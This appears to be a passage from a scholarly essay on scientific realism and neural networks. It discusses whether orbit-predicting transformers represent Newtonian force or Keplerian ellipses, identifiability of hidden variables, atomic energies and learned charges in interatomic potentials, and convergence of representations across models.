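Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may erase what the network had learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the weights unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from one of the network's later layers. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw input and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation was about −0.9, as if gravity pushed the planet away.

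They also found that the units fine-tuning altered most tracked a planet's speed and distance less well afterward, but tracked mass as well as before. In the fine-tuning data they examined, every star had the same mass as the Sun, and they argue that such narrow data did little to make the network retain a general representation of the physics. This explanation is consistent with the result on our own solar system, but the network also failed Vafa and colleagues' larger force test, which used stars of between half and five solar masses.

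Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested a network that was bad at predicting simulated supernovae. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy was off by 140% on average. After full fine-tuning the error was only 18%, because the network had learned to predict internal energy during the fine-tuning.

This makes it hard to conclude from a failed fine-tuning test that a network contains no trace of force, but it doesn't show that the network had found Newton's law. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on their probe's readings, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus an unexplained sine term. A simpler candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and got the size of the force on Uranus wrong by about 70%. The network seems to contain a rough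 version of the force, but nobody has shown by intervention that it uses this version to predict orbits.

### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the original network had failed and how to fix it. They found one problem in how the network represents its input. Each bin starts as a random list of 768 numbers, so two neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn which bins are close together. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained lists, R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. They argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't reliably work out distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

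This probably explains part of the failure, but a network that predicts positions almost perfectly must recover them accurately somewhere, perhaps in a later layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Liu and colleagues do show that the number of bins matters. In small experiments on sine waves, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it.

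Liu and colleagues then dropped the bins and gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. One reason may be that small errors build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in, until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, these networks beat the ones with bins at every amount of training data they tried.

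The force still wasn't clearly detectable in the network until the researchers changed the context length, the number of past positions the network can see. They probed each network for the force and the parameters of the ellipse.

| Context length | Force, R² | Ellipse parameters, R² | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

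At intermediate lengths, the networks changed gradually from one type to the other. Liu and colleagues call the first type Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

The Keplerian network predicted better, probably because it is less sensitive to errors in its input positions. The force formula doubles the current position and subtracts the previous one, so errors of 0.01 in each can add up to an error of 0.03 in the next. If we fit an ellipse to 100 positions, many of their errors cancel out.

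Both networks had enough information for either route. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the current position alone fixes the acceleration, and two positions a known time apart are normally enough to fix the ellipse too. The difference between the networks comes from what they computed. But if the stars had different masses, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions wouldn't be enough to determine how strongly the star pulls, and a network would need at least a third. So we can't conclude that the original network would have learned Newton's law if it had been given only two positions at a time.

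It's also unclear how the Newtonian network uses the force. In Liu and colleagues' data, the most elongated of the smallest orbits pass within 0.1 units of the star, where the acceleration is 100. The simple force formula multiplies this acceleration by Δt², so it would move the planet 4 units in one step, on an orbit only 1 unit long, and throw it out of the system. A network that gets such orbits right must be doing something more complicated, and a probe can't show what that is. Liu and colleagues didn't report any interventions, so they showed that the force was easy to read from one network and the ellipse from the other, but not that either network used that information.

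### Whether the ellipse is real too

An instrumentalist can point out that force was harder to read from the model that predicted better. We should expect the opposite if knowledge of the force law best explained accurate prediction. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) treats the orbit experiments as a reminder that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence". *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that a model can be extremely useful even if its internal picture of the physics is wrong.

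But the Keplerian network does represent real properties of the orbit. An orbit has a longest and a shortest diameter whether or not anyone trains a network on it. It also has a Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which Liu and colleagues included among their ellipse parameters. This vector is the arrow (e₁, e₂) multiplied by GM, and it stays constant as the planet moves because the force follows an inverse-square law. A realist can say that the network succeeded by finding real quantities, and that realism doesn't require them to be the ones in Newton's equation.

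The realist can go further, because Kepler's laws contain the force law. Let h be twice the area that the line from the star sweeps out per unit of time. If h is constant, the acceleration must point straight at the star, so we need only its size, f. Two expressions for how the distance r accelerates then have to agree:

from the constant h: h²/r³ − f

from differentiating the ellipse equation twice: fp/r − f

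Setting them equal gives f = h²/(pr²), which is an inverse-square law. Kepler's third law, which relates the size of an orbit to its period, adds that h²/p is the same for all of a star's planets. (In Newton's theory it equals GM.)

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained on simulated positions and velocities, with no physical labels, has internal variables that follow Kepler's third law. Under this law, an orbit's frequency is proportional to its semi-major axis (half its longest diameter) to the power −1.5. The frequencies inside the network gave a power of −1.4991. Any network that predicts a repeating motion accurately has to reproduce its period, so this agreement is less surprising than it looks and may be better evidence about the orbits than about how the network represents them.

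The realist is right that the ellipse is real, but this is a weak objection to van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, because the ellipse describes a planet's observable path. A constructive empiricist could believe everything the Keplerian network gets right. The force is unobservable, and the better predictor represented it less clearly.

Newton's law applies more widely than Kepler's ellipses because forces from several bodies add up. It also covers a planet with two stars, for example, whose path is generally not an ellipse. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a Newtonian network could handle situations completely unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. They also call the Keplerian network a curve-fitter, which understates what it does. Freeborn imagines a seventeenth-century network that does only fit curves, drawing one smooth line through a planet's recorded longitudes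 and another through its latitudes. Kepler did better by treating both as consequences of a single ellipse in space.

Instrumentalists also have reason to care whether a model's success extends to new tasks. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, argues that the public would probably be content with predictions and their benefits even if nobody understood anything, but it cites Vafa and colleagues' experiment as a reason not to give up on understanding so quickly. Their Othello results give this some support, since networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better when trained to answer new questions about the board.

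### Building in Newton's laws of motion

A few years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered the law of gravity from a network. They used 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network computed a vector for every pair of bodies, added up the vectors acting on each body, and divided the sum by an adjustable number for that body to predict its acceleration. They also required the vectors between two bodies to be equal and opposite.

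These rules are Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the arrows represent forces and the adjustable numbers represent masses. The rules don't include a formula for how the force depends on mass or distance, so the network had to learn that from the data, along with the masses. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that computes the arrows. Newton's law of gravity had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidate formulas.

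The masses fitted alongside the learned force were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the learned force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. This is a good example for realists who think simplicity is a sign of truth, because here the simpler description was both true and better at prediction.

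This result is a weaker example of a network discovering hidden structure. The designers had already given the network places for forces and masses, and they say that they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions. The data also contained some theory, because they came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which gets its positions by fitting equations of motion, including gravity, to astronomical observations. The network contributed the form of the force, but its design already assumed that there was a force. This fits well with Kieval's view that theory in a network's design helps it to represent its target.

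### What would change either side's mind

More recent work has given networks less physics than Lemos and colleagues did. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits and had some of them also output the planet's angular momentum, which is proportional to the area the planet's orbit sweeps out per unit of time. They used this extra output only during training. Over five training runs, the extra output cut the average squared error of the forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and forecasts improved in every run.

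A realist would expect this, since angular momentum is a real quantity. But almost any extra task might help a network learn, so Christou and colleagues also tried a quantity that changes along the orbit. With that quantity, the average error rose to 2.02. But angular momentum gave the better forecasts in only three of the five runs, so a few bad runs must account for much of the difference in the averages.

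Their other results show that a more accurate network can be less physically consistent. In the main comparison, the most accurate network used the distances and relative motions of the bodies to suggest the next step. But angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more in its forecasts than in a less accurate network's. When they added a training objective that reduced this drift, the position error more than doubled. A realist who expects models that predict better to also capture the physics better has to explain such cases.

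Two kinds of experiment would help most. One is intervention, in which researchers could change the force represented inside Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network and check whether the planet's predicted path bends by the right amount, then do the same with the ellipse parameters in the Keplerian one. According to a research highlight from IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, researchers have already run correlational and causal tests on transformers that had learned to predict a simpler system, an oscillator such as a weight on a spring. They concluded that the transformers compute a matrix exponential, a standard method physicists use for the same problem.

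The other is to test networks on systems where the two routes give different answers. For example, researchers could train a network only on planets with one star, then give it a planet with two. If it predicted the path correctly, and if changing its internal forces changed the predicted path as Newton's law requires, it would be hard to maintain that the force was just a label researchers had attached to some numbers. That would weaken the view that networks posit nothing. If networks predicted such paths accurately, but changing the force or any equivalent quantity researchers could think of had no effect on the predictions, realists would have to give up the claim that accurate prediction depends on representing the real variables.

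So far, networks have handled much easier changes poorly. When Christou and colleagues added another body to a system, their transformer's predictions for the original bodies got worse, even though the simulation included no force between the new body and the original ones.

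## How many different hidden variables fit the same data? Identifiability and the energies of atoms

The Keplerian and Newtonian networks both predicted orbits well, but they differed in which variables researchers could read from them most clearly. Philosophers call it underdetermination when different accounts of what lies behind the data fit the data equally well. For some models, mathematicians can work out exactly how much the hidden variables could differ and still fit the data. A model's hidden variables are identifiable if the data determine them, apart from a stated set of harmless changes such as a change of units. If they aren't, we can't tell from even perfect predictions which hidden variables are the real ones.

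### Changes that no prediction reveals

Suppose the rolling-ball network computes two internal numbers, the ball's position x and its speed v, and predicts the position half a second ahead as

x + 0.5v

We can build another network whose internal numbers are a = x + v and b = x − v, and whose last layer computes

0.75a + 0.25b

Substituting a = x + v and b = x − v into this formula gives x + 0.5v again, so the two networks make the same prediction for every ball, even though neither a nor b is the speed. For a ball with x = 2 and v = 4, the second network has a = 6 and b = −2, and both networks predict 4.

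The same trick works for longer lists of numbers. Let h be the list of internal numbers and W the table of weights that the next layer applies to it. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, replace h with Ah, and replace W with WA⁻¹. Then

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = W(A⁻¹A)h = Wh

The matrix can rotate, stretch or mix the internal numbers, as long as the earlier layers can produce the new list. They can if h comes from a linear step. If the units replace negative totals with zero, mixing their outputs usually fails, but we can still reorder the units, or double one unit's output and halve the weights applied to it.

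This freedom doesn't affect a linear probe, which can recover the speed from the second network as (a − b)/2, so the claim that the network contains the speed still holds. But a researcher who says that one particular unit represents the speed needs evidence other than the network's predictions.

### What it takes to fix a hidden variable

The problem is harder if nobody knows what the real variables are. Many researchers have tried to build networks that take unlabelled data, such as images, and recover the independent factors that produced them, such as an object's shape and position. They call a representation "disentangled" if each number in it depends on only one factor.

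Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the data alone can't guarantee this. Let z be a list of two or more independent factors, so that its probability density is the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u

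∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere

The first line means that the new variables f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones, and the second means that every new variable depends on every old one. A model that starts from the new variables, undoes f, and then continues like the original model produces the same observations, so no algorithm can determine from the observations alone which model is right.

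For example, two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, might each follow a standard bell curve. Plotting them against each other gives a round cloud of points that looks the same when turned by 45 degrees. The turned variables, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, are also independent and each follow a standard bell curve.

A method could still succeed if its inductive bias happened to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without using the true factors, which someone trying to discover an unknown variable would not know.

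Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, found conditions under which the data do determine the factors. Their method needs an extra observed variable, u, such as the time of each observation. The factors must be independent once we know u, and their distributions must change with u. Suppose that at one time the two factors have variances of 1 and 4. The cloud is now stretched, and if we turn it by 45 degrees, the new variables have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. They are no longer independent, so the method can rule them out.

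If the distributions vary enough, then any two models that fit the data equally well are related by

Tᵢ*(zᵢ*) = Tᵢ′(zᵢ′)

where the starred factors are the true ones and each T is a function of a single factor. So each true factor matches one learned factor, perhaps in a different order and on a different scale. The scale can even be curved, so a learned variable might be the cube of the speed. On artificial data, Khemakhem and colleagues' method came close to the true distribution of the hidden factors, and a standard method did not.

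A realist could use this theorem to defend a hidden variable, but only by assuming that the real factors are independent once we know u. That assumption fails, for example, if u is the colour of a ball rolling down a slope from different starting points, because position and speed tend to rise together whatever the colour. We can't infer from the network's accuracy that the assumption holds, so the evidence has to come from what we know about the system.

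### When predictions agree only approximately

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that choose among a fixed set of answers, as many image classifiers and language models do. Such a model computes a list of numbers f(x) for each input x and has another list g(y) for each possible answer y. The probability it gives to an answer is proportional to

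exp(f(x) · g(y))

where the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. Suppose two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer, and their lists vary in enough directions. Earlier work had proved that their internal numbers must then satisfy

f(x) = Af′(x)

for some invertible matrix A, with the opposite change in g. This is the mixing we saw in the ball network, and the theorem means that no other freedom remains at this layer. A structural realist would be pleased with this result, because it means that perfect agreement in predictions forces the two models to share a structure.

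But two trained networks rarely agree perfectly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that near agreement guarantees much less than perfect agreement does. One classifier might arrange its classes around a circle in the order cat, dog, ship, truck, and another in the order cat, ship, dog, truck. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Yet if both classifiers are almost certain of the right answer for every picture, their probabilities are nearly identical. They differ only over which wrong answers are slightly more likely, and making both classifiers more confident shrinks that difference as far as we like without changing either arrangement.

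They found something similar in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some networks performed about equally well but had substantially different internal representations. Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter measure of agreement, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so that very unlikely answers count too. They proved that models close by this measure must have similar representations, and in experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other. So equal test scores tell us little about whether two networks contain the same variables, but the probabilities they assign to wrong answers can tell us more.

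### Splitting an energy between two atoms

Materials science has a practical version of this problem. The training data for an interatomic potential contain total energies and forces, but not the per-atom energies that it adds up. Consider two atoms a distance r apart, with an interaction energy V(r). We can divide it between them as

E₁ = ½(1 + γ)V(r)

E₂ = ½(1 − γ)V(r)

The total is V(r) whatever γ is, so the force, −dV/dr, doesn't depend on γ. If V is −4 electronvolts (eV), then γ = 0 gives each atom −2 eV, and γ = 0.5 gives them −3 and −1 eV. *Gauge invariance of thermal transport coefficients* (2016) describes any such division as arbitrary. Physicists call this a choice of gauge, a convention that changes the numbers in a calculation but nothing we can measure.

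Training on varied compositions removes some of this freedom. Suppose a model is trained only on gallium arsenide crystals with equal numbers of gallium and arsenic atoms. We could add 1 eV to the energy it assigns each gallium atom and subtract 1 eV from the energy it assigns each arsenic atom, and no crystal's total energy would change. But for a structure with 50 gallium atoms and 30 arsenic atoms, the total would rise by 20 eV. If the training data include structures like that, this shift would produce a large error.

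The model can still shift energy between atoms in other ways. For example, it can move some energy from the arsenic atom to the gallium atom in every gallium–arsenic pair, by an amount that depends on the distance between them. The total energy and the forces stay the same for any composition, because the gallium atom gains exactly what the arsenic atom loses. If the network is flexible enough to represent such transfers, its inductive bias determines which way of dividing the energy it learns.

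### How firmly the data hold an atom's energy

Michele Ceriotti's group at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne developed a way to measure this freedom. In *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models*, Chong, Grasselli and colleagues (2023) call it the local prediction rigidity, or LPR. They take a trained model, force its energy for one atom to change by a small amount ε, and let the rest of the model readjust. The training loss L, which is half the sum of the squared errors, then rises by approximately

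½ × LPR × ε²

If the rigidity is zero, the data don't care how much energy that atom has.

A tiny model with two adjustable numbers, an energy for gallium and one for arsenic, shows how this works. Its only training example is a molecule with one atom of each. If we raise either energy by ε, the other can fall by ε and the loss stays the same, so both have a rigidity of 0. Suppose we add a lone gallium atom to the training data. Raising the gallium energy by ε now adds ½ε² to the loss, which gives a rigidity of 1. If we raise the arsenic energy by ε instead, the loss is smallest when the gallium energy falls by ε/2. This leaves an error of ε/2 on each example and adds ¼ε² to the loss, so arsenic's rigidity rises to ½, even though the new example contains no arsenic.

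Chong and colleagues found the same pattern in more realistic models. When they trained a model on gallium arsenide with equal numbers of gallium and arsenic atoms, the split of energy between the two elements was almost completely arbitrary. Replacing 10% of the training structures with other compositions made the split much less arbitrary. In disordered carbon, adding a single diamond crystal to the training set made the atoms' energies less arbitrary, even for atoms that were not bonded as in diamond. All the atoms in a perfect diamond have identical surroundings, so the model has to give each an equal share of the total energy.

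They also tested models of carbon films, starting from 1,000 training structures. Replacing ten of these with diamond-like crystals raised the rigidity of the most similar atoms in the films by 31% on average. Ten graphite-like crystals raised it by 54%, and five of each by 36%. The estimated uncertainty in the atoms' energies fell by as much as 87%, but this improvement did not show up in the model's error on total energies, which went from 12% to at most 14%.

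It is less clear how this applies to neural networks. In simpler carbon models, the energies of diamond-like atoms were the most certain because the data contained many such atoms, but a small neural network didn't follow this pattern. In *Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry*, Chong, Bigi and colleagues (2024) retrained three kinds of neural network ten times each on different parts of their data. The energies of atoms with low rigidity varied most between runs, so we can still use rigidity to identify the energies we should trust least.

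The same paper also shows that a label chosen by a model's designers can mislead. One type of potential adds up terms meant for pairs of atoms, groups of three, and so on. After training on silicon clusters that included pairs, it accurately predicted the curve of energy against distance for two silicon atoms. But its pair term looked nothing like that curve, because the other terms supplied the rest of the energy. When the researchers removed the overlap between the terms, the pair term matched the curve.

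An arbitrary split can also make predictions worse on new cases. Researchers trained another model, which had a short-range and a long-range part, on pairs of water molecules, then used it to predict the energies of single ones. When the two parts overlapped, the typical error was 939 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), and more training data made it worse. When they didn't overlap, the error was 7.6 meV. So even an instrumentalist, who doesn't care which split is true, may have a practical reason to prefer one.

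### A stable split can still be a convention

High rigidity means that models trained on the same kind of data should agree about an atom's energy, but not that the atom really has that energy. Researchers disagree about whether a correct atomic energy even exists. *Atomic energy mapping of neural network potential* (2019) treats atomic energies as something for networks to infer from total energies, and reports silicon models with accurate totals but "incorrect" atomic energies. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that such local quantities don't correspond to anything we can physically observe.

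Shimamura and Nomura (2026), in *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*, show how far apart two splits can be. Their reference, interacting quantum atoms (IQA), divides space into a region for each atom. It then uses quantum mechanics to calculate the energy within each region and between each pair of regions. They built a network with separate outputs for these two kinds of energy and trained versions of it with and without IQA values for the energy within each atom. The errors on test molecules were:

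| Training data | Total energy (eV) | Forces (eV/Å) | Energy within an atom, compared with IQA (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energies and forces only | 0.955 | 0.082 | 12.3 |
| Also IQA energies within atoms | about the same | 0.084 | 0.2 |

In one molecule, IQA assigned a carbon atom 16.9 eV, and the network trained only on energies and forces assigned it −5.0 eV. Both versions of the network predicted the measurable quantities about equally well. Shimamura and Nomura acknowledge that the total energy has no unique decomposition without an added theoretical rule, and IQA is one such rule. So the difference shows only that the network hadn't learned IQA's way of dividing the energy, not that it was wrong about the atoms.

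Measuring a material's thermal conductivity would not show which split is right, even though simulations calculate conductivity by following how the atoms' energies move around. *The nuts and bolts of gauge invariance of heat transport* (2025) explains that adding a constant to the energy of every atom of one element changes the calculated flow of energy but not the conductivity. The 2016 paper on gauge invariance had reached the same conclusion about different ways of sharing the energy of a pair of atoms.

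This is a good case for instrumentalism about atomic energies. The model needs them for its calculation, but no known measurement favours one way of assigning them. A realist can agree and still believe in the total energy, the forces and the conductivity, which are the same however the total energy is divided among the atoms.

### Learning charges from energies and forces

Some interatomic potentials also posit an electric charge for each atom. Cheng (2024), in *Latent Ewald summation for machine learning of long-range interactions*, introduced a method in which a network computes a hidden number, q, for each atom from its surroundings. The model uses these numbers to calculate a long-range energy, which for two atoms far apart has the form of Coulomb's law:

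C × q₁q₂ / r

where C is a constant. The training data contain no charges.

Because charges enter the energy as products, the data can constrain them more than they constrain atomic energies. With two atoms, the energy fixes only q₁q₂, so charges of 1 and −1 fit as well as 2 and −½. But suppose we have three atoms, and the energies at different distances tell us that q₁q₂ = −2, q₁q₃ = −2 and q₂q₃ = 1. Then

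q₁² = (q₁q₂)(q₁q₃) / (q₂q₃) = 4

and the charges must be either 2, −1 and −1, or −2, 1 and 1. Only the overall sign is still open. This calculation assumes that the charges stay constant and that nothing else in the model can imitate a Coulomb force.

*Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces* (Kim, King and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a simulated gas of 128 particles, half with charge +1 and half with charge −1. Ten snapshots were enough for the network to recover the charges almost exactly, once the researchers had corrected the overall sign. In this case the hidden variable was certainly real, because the researchers had put it into the simulation.

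Real molecules are harder because atoms share electrons, and there is no unique way to divide the shared charge among them. But we can observe a molecule's dipole moment, which measures how far its positive and negative charge are separated. We can calculate it by multiplying each atom's charge by its position and adding the results.

Kim and colleagues trained a network on the energies and forces of small molecules made of two amino acids, then used its hidden charges to calculate dipole moments for molecules it hadn't seen. The results matched values from density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method for quantum calculations, with an R² of 0.993. The hidden charges on individual atoms differed considerably from a set of charges that chemists derive from DFT, yet both sets gave accurate dipoles. So the data seem to determine the dipole but not how much charge belongs to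 each atom.

### Checking the charges against something else

In *Machine learning interatomic potential can infer electrical response*, Zhong, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the hidden charges with a quantity further from the training data, the Born effective charge. This is the change in a material's polarization, its overall separation of charge, when one atom moves. It also gives the force on that atom in an electric field:

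Z* = ∂P/∂r = ∂F/∂ℰ

Here P is the polarization, r is the atom's position, F is the force on the atom, and ℰ is the field. The network had learned only from energies and forces without any applied field.

Its values agreed well with separate DFT calculations for ordinary water. The typical error was 0.136 of an electron's charge for hot, compressed water and 0.586 along the main directions for the crystal lead titanate. The second error is fairly large, but the network correctly predicted that some atoms in this crystal respond much more strongly than their usual ionic charges would suggest.

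A check like this can distinguish between hidden variables that fit the training data about equally well, because it depends on them in a different way. Suppose we multiply every hidden charge by 1.3. In a small training sample, the short-range part of the model can compensate for much of the resulting change in energy, so the fit gets only slightly worse. But the predicted force from an electric field also grows by a factor of 1.3, and a calculation or experiment with a field would reveal the error. Thermal conductivity can't provide such a check on atomic energies because it is the same however the total energy is divided among the atoms.

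Zhong and colleagues' network learned the pattern of the hidden charges but not their scale, which the researchers had to set using outside information. The electrons in a material partly screen electric fields, and the researchers corrected for this by multiplying the hidden charges by the square root of a screening constant. The constant, which came from DFT, was 1.83 for water and 7.53 for lead titanate, so the charges grew by factors of about 1.35 and 2.74.

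The check against Born effective charges also compares one calculation with another, because DFT supplied both the training energies and the reference values. It shows that the network can extract information about electric fields that was only implicit in the energies. But if DFT describes a material badly, the network and the reference values may share the same error, and their agreement would be weak evidence about the material itself.

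Zhong and colleagues also compared some results with experiments. They simulated water and used the learned charges to predict which infrared frequencies it absorbs, and the main peaks closely matched the measured ones. They then recalculated the spectrum from the same simulated motion of the atoms, but with fixed charges of +1 for hydrogen and −2 for oxygen. The match was much worse, and a peak due to the stretching of hydrogen bonds disappeared. The atoms moved identically in both calculations, so the improvement must have come from the learned charges. Fixed charges of that size are a weak baseline, but this is still good evidence that the network had learned something about real water.

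For lead titanate, the predicted polarization was 82 microcoulombs per square centimetre, and the measured value is 81. This match is less impressive than it looks because DFT gets the shape of the crystal wrong, and the researchers applied an artificial pressure in the simulation to bring it close to the measured shape. The prediction also relied on the screening constant from DFT.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the hidden charges are physical charges. *Exact periodic electrostatics for latent-charge machine-learning potentials* (Ibrahim, 2026) gives reasons for a weaker conclusion. Ibrahim trained pairs of models that differed in whether the charges had to add up to the correct total. On two sets of water data, the charges in the paired models had correlations of 1.00 and −0.98, so they agreed almost perfectly except for scale and, in one case, sign.

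For small clusters of sodium and chlorine, the correlation was only 0.61. Every cluster had a real charge of +1, but in the model without the constraint, the hidden charges added up to about +0.2 for one kind of cluster and −0.8 for the other. That model predicted energies nearly as accurately as the constrained one, with an error of 0.58 meV per atom compared with 0.42. Even the constrained model gave some chlorine atoms a positive charge, although chemists expect chlorine in salt to be negative.

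So the evidence supports believing in the electrical response these models predict, at least for materials where someone has checked it, but not in the exact charge on each atom. Ibrahim also points out that the water models learned from boxes only about 12 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The data therefore don't determine how the models screen charges over longer distances, and this behaviour depends on the particular trained model.

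Researchers want to use these models at much larger scales. *Scalable long-range machine learning interatomic potentials with electrical response* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a version that can handle 5.2 million atoms on four graphics processors. Conventional quantum calculations can't reach that size, so only an experiment could directly check the whole system.

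## Do independently trained models arrive at the same internal structure?

Zhong and colleagues could check their network's hidden charges because physicists know how charges respond to an electric field. When a variable is unfamiliar, researchers may not know what to measure, but they can still train several networks separately and see whether each one learns the same variable.

Perrin made a similar argument for molecules, based on the agreement between very different methods of measuring Avogadro's number. Suppose there were no molecules, and each new method had a one in ten chance of giving a result close to the first by luck. The chance that three more methods would all do so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

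We can multiply the probabilities like this only if the methods go wrong independently. Perrin's methods were different enough to make that plausible, since a mistake about the size of his resin grains wouldn't affect an estimate based on the colour of the sky. But suppose there is a 5% chance that one shared mistake pushes every method to the same wrong value. Then the chance that the methods would agree even if molecules didn't exist is at least 5%, however many methods we add. Similarly, if a thousand networks are trained on the same flawed data, their agreement may be no better evidence than the result from one network.

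### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the current research on agreement between networks responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the training data, such as photographs and captions. Huh and colleagues relate their idea to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth.

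Two networks may have different numbers of units, so we can't compare them unit by unit. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treats as similar. They gave pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model represented most similarly to it, and measured what fraction appeared on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement.

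They suggest three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealized world, in which certain networks learn to represent two observations a and b so that

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and we could work out the event from either, then pictures and captions have the same probabilities. The two networks therefore learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so this assumption holds only roughly at best.

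Huh and colleagues' argument also applies only to systems that do many tasks well. They give protein structure prediction as an example of a specialized task for which a network might find shortcuts, or even a useful representation "detached from reality". So we can't assume that scientific models converge just because general-purpose ones do.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 59 models. Some take in the positions of atoms, others take in a molecule written as a string of characters or a protein's sequence or structure, and a few are ordinary language models. The researchers ran them on two datasets of molecules, two of inorganic materials and one of proteins, and recorded the last internal layer before the output.

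Their main measure, centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment (CKNNA), also compares neighbours, but gives more weight to pairs that both models represent as very similar. Suppose two models, A and B, represent four substances, and we look only at each one's nearest neighbour:

| Substance | Nearest neighbour in A | Nearest neighbour in B |
|---|---|---|
| Table salt | Potassium chloride | Potassium chloride |
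| Potassium chloride | Table salt | Table salt |
| Diamond | Silicon | Table salt |
| Silicon | Diamond | Potassium chloride |

The models agree on two neighbours out of four, so simple overlap is 0.5. Now suppose that, after we subtract the average similarity, the two salts have a similarity of 2 in both models, and the other neighbouring pairs have a similarity of 1. For the neighbours the models share, we multiply A's similarity by B's and add up the results, which gives 4 + 4 = 8. Comparing each model with itself gives 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. Then

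CKNNA = 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8

Edamadaka and colleagues usually used 25 neighbours and 50,000 structures.

On small molecules, models that take strings as input agreed more with each other than with models that take atomic positions. The best mixed pairs, with one model of each kind, still agreed more than any pair of language and vision models that Huh and colleagues had reported. Models of protein sequence agreed with models of protein structure almost twice as strongly as the best mixed pairs for small molecules did.

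The researchers also measured how accurately the interatomic potentials predicted the energies of 1,000 inorganic materials. The smaller a model's error, the more its internal representation resembled that of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. A realist would hope to find this pattern.

However, training data may explain part of the trend. The 1,000 materials came from OMat24, a dataset that was also part of UMA Medium's training data. Other models trained on OMat24 had an advantage in predicting these energies, and the shared data may also have made them resemble UMA Medium. In general, two models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike on these materials than two with the same architecture but different data. But data can't explain the whole trend, because within one family of models trained on the same data, the larger and more accurate ones were also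 closer to UMA Medium.

MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was quite unlike those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they point out that one of those other models does much better on a more varied test. They may be right, but that means a model can predict well within its range without sharing the common structure.

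### Agreement between models that fail

The results were very different on OMol25, a dataset of often larger and more complex molecules, unlike those most of the models had trained on. Nearly all the models predicted badly, but their representations contained almost the same information.

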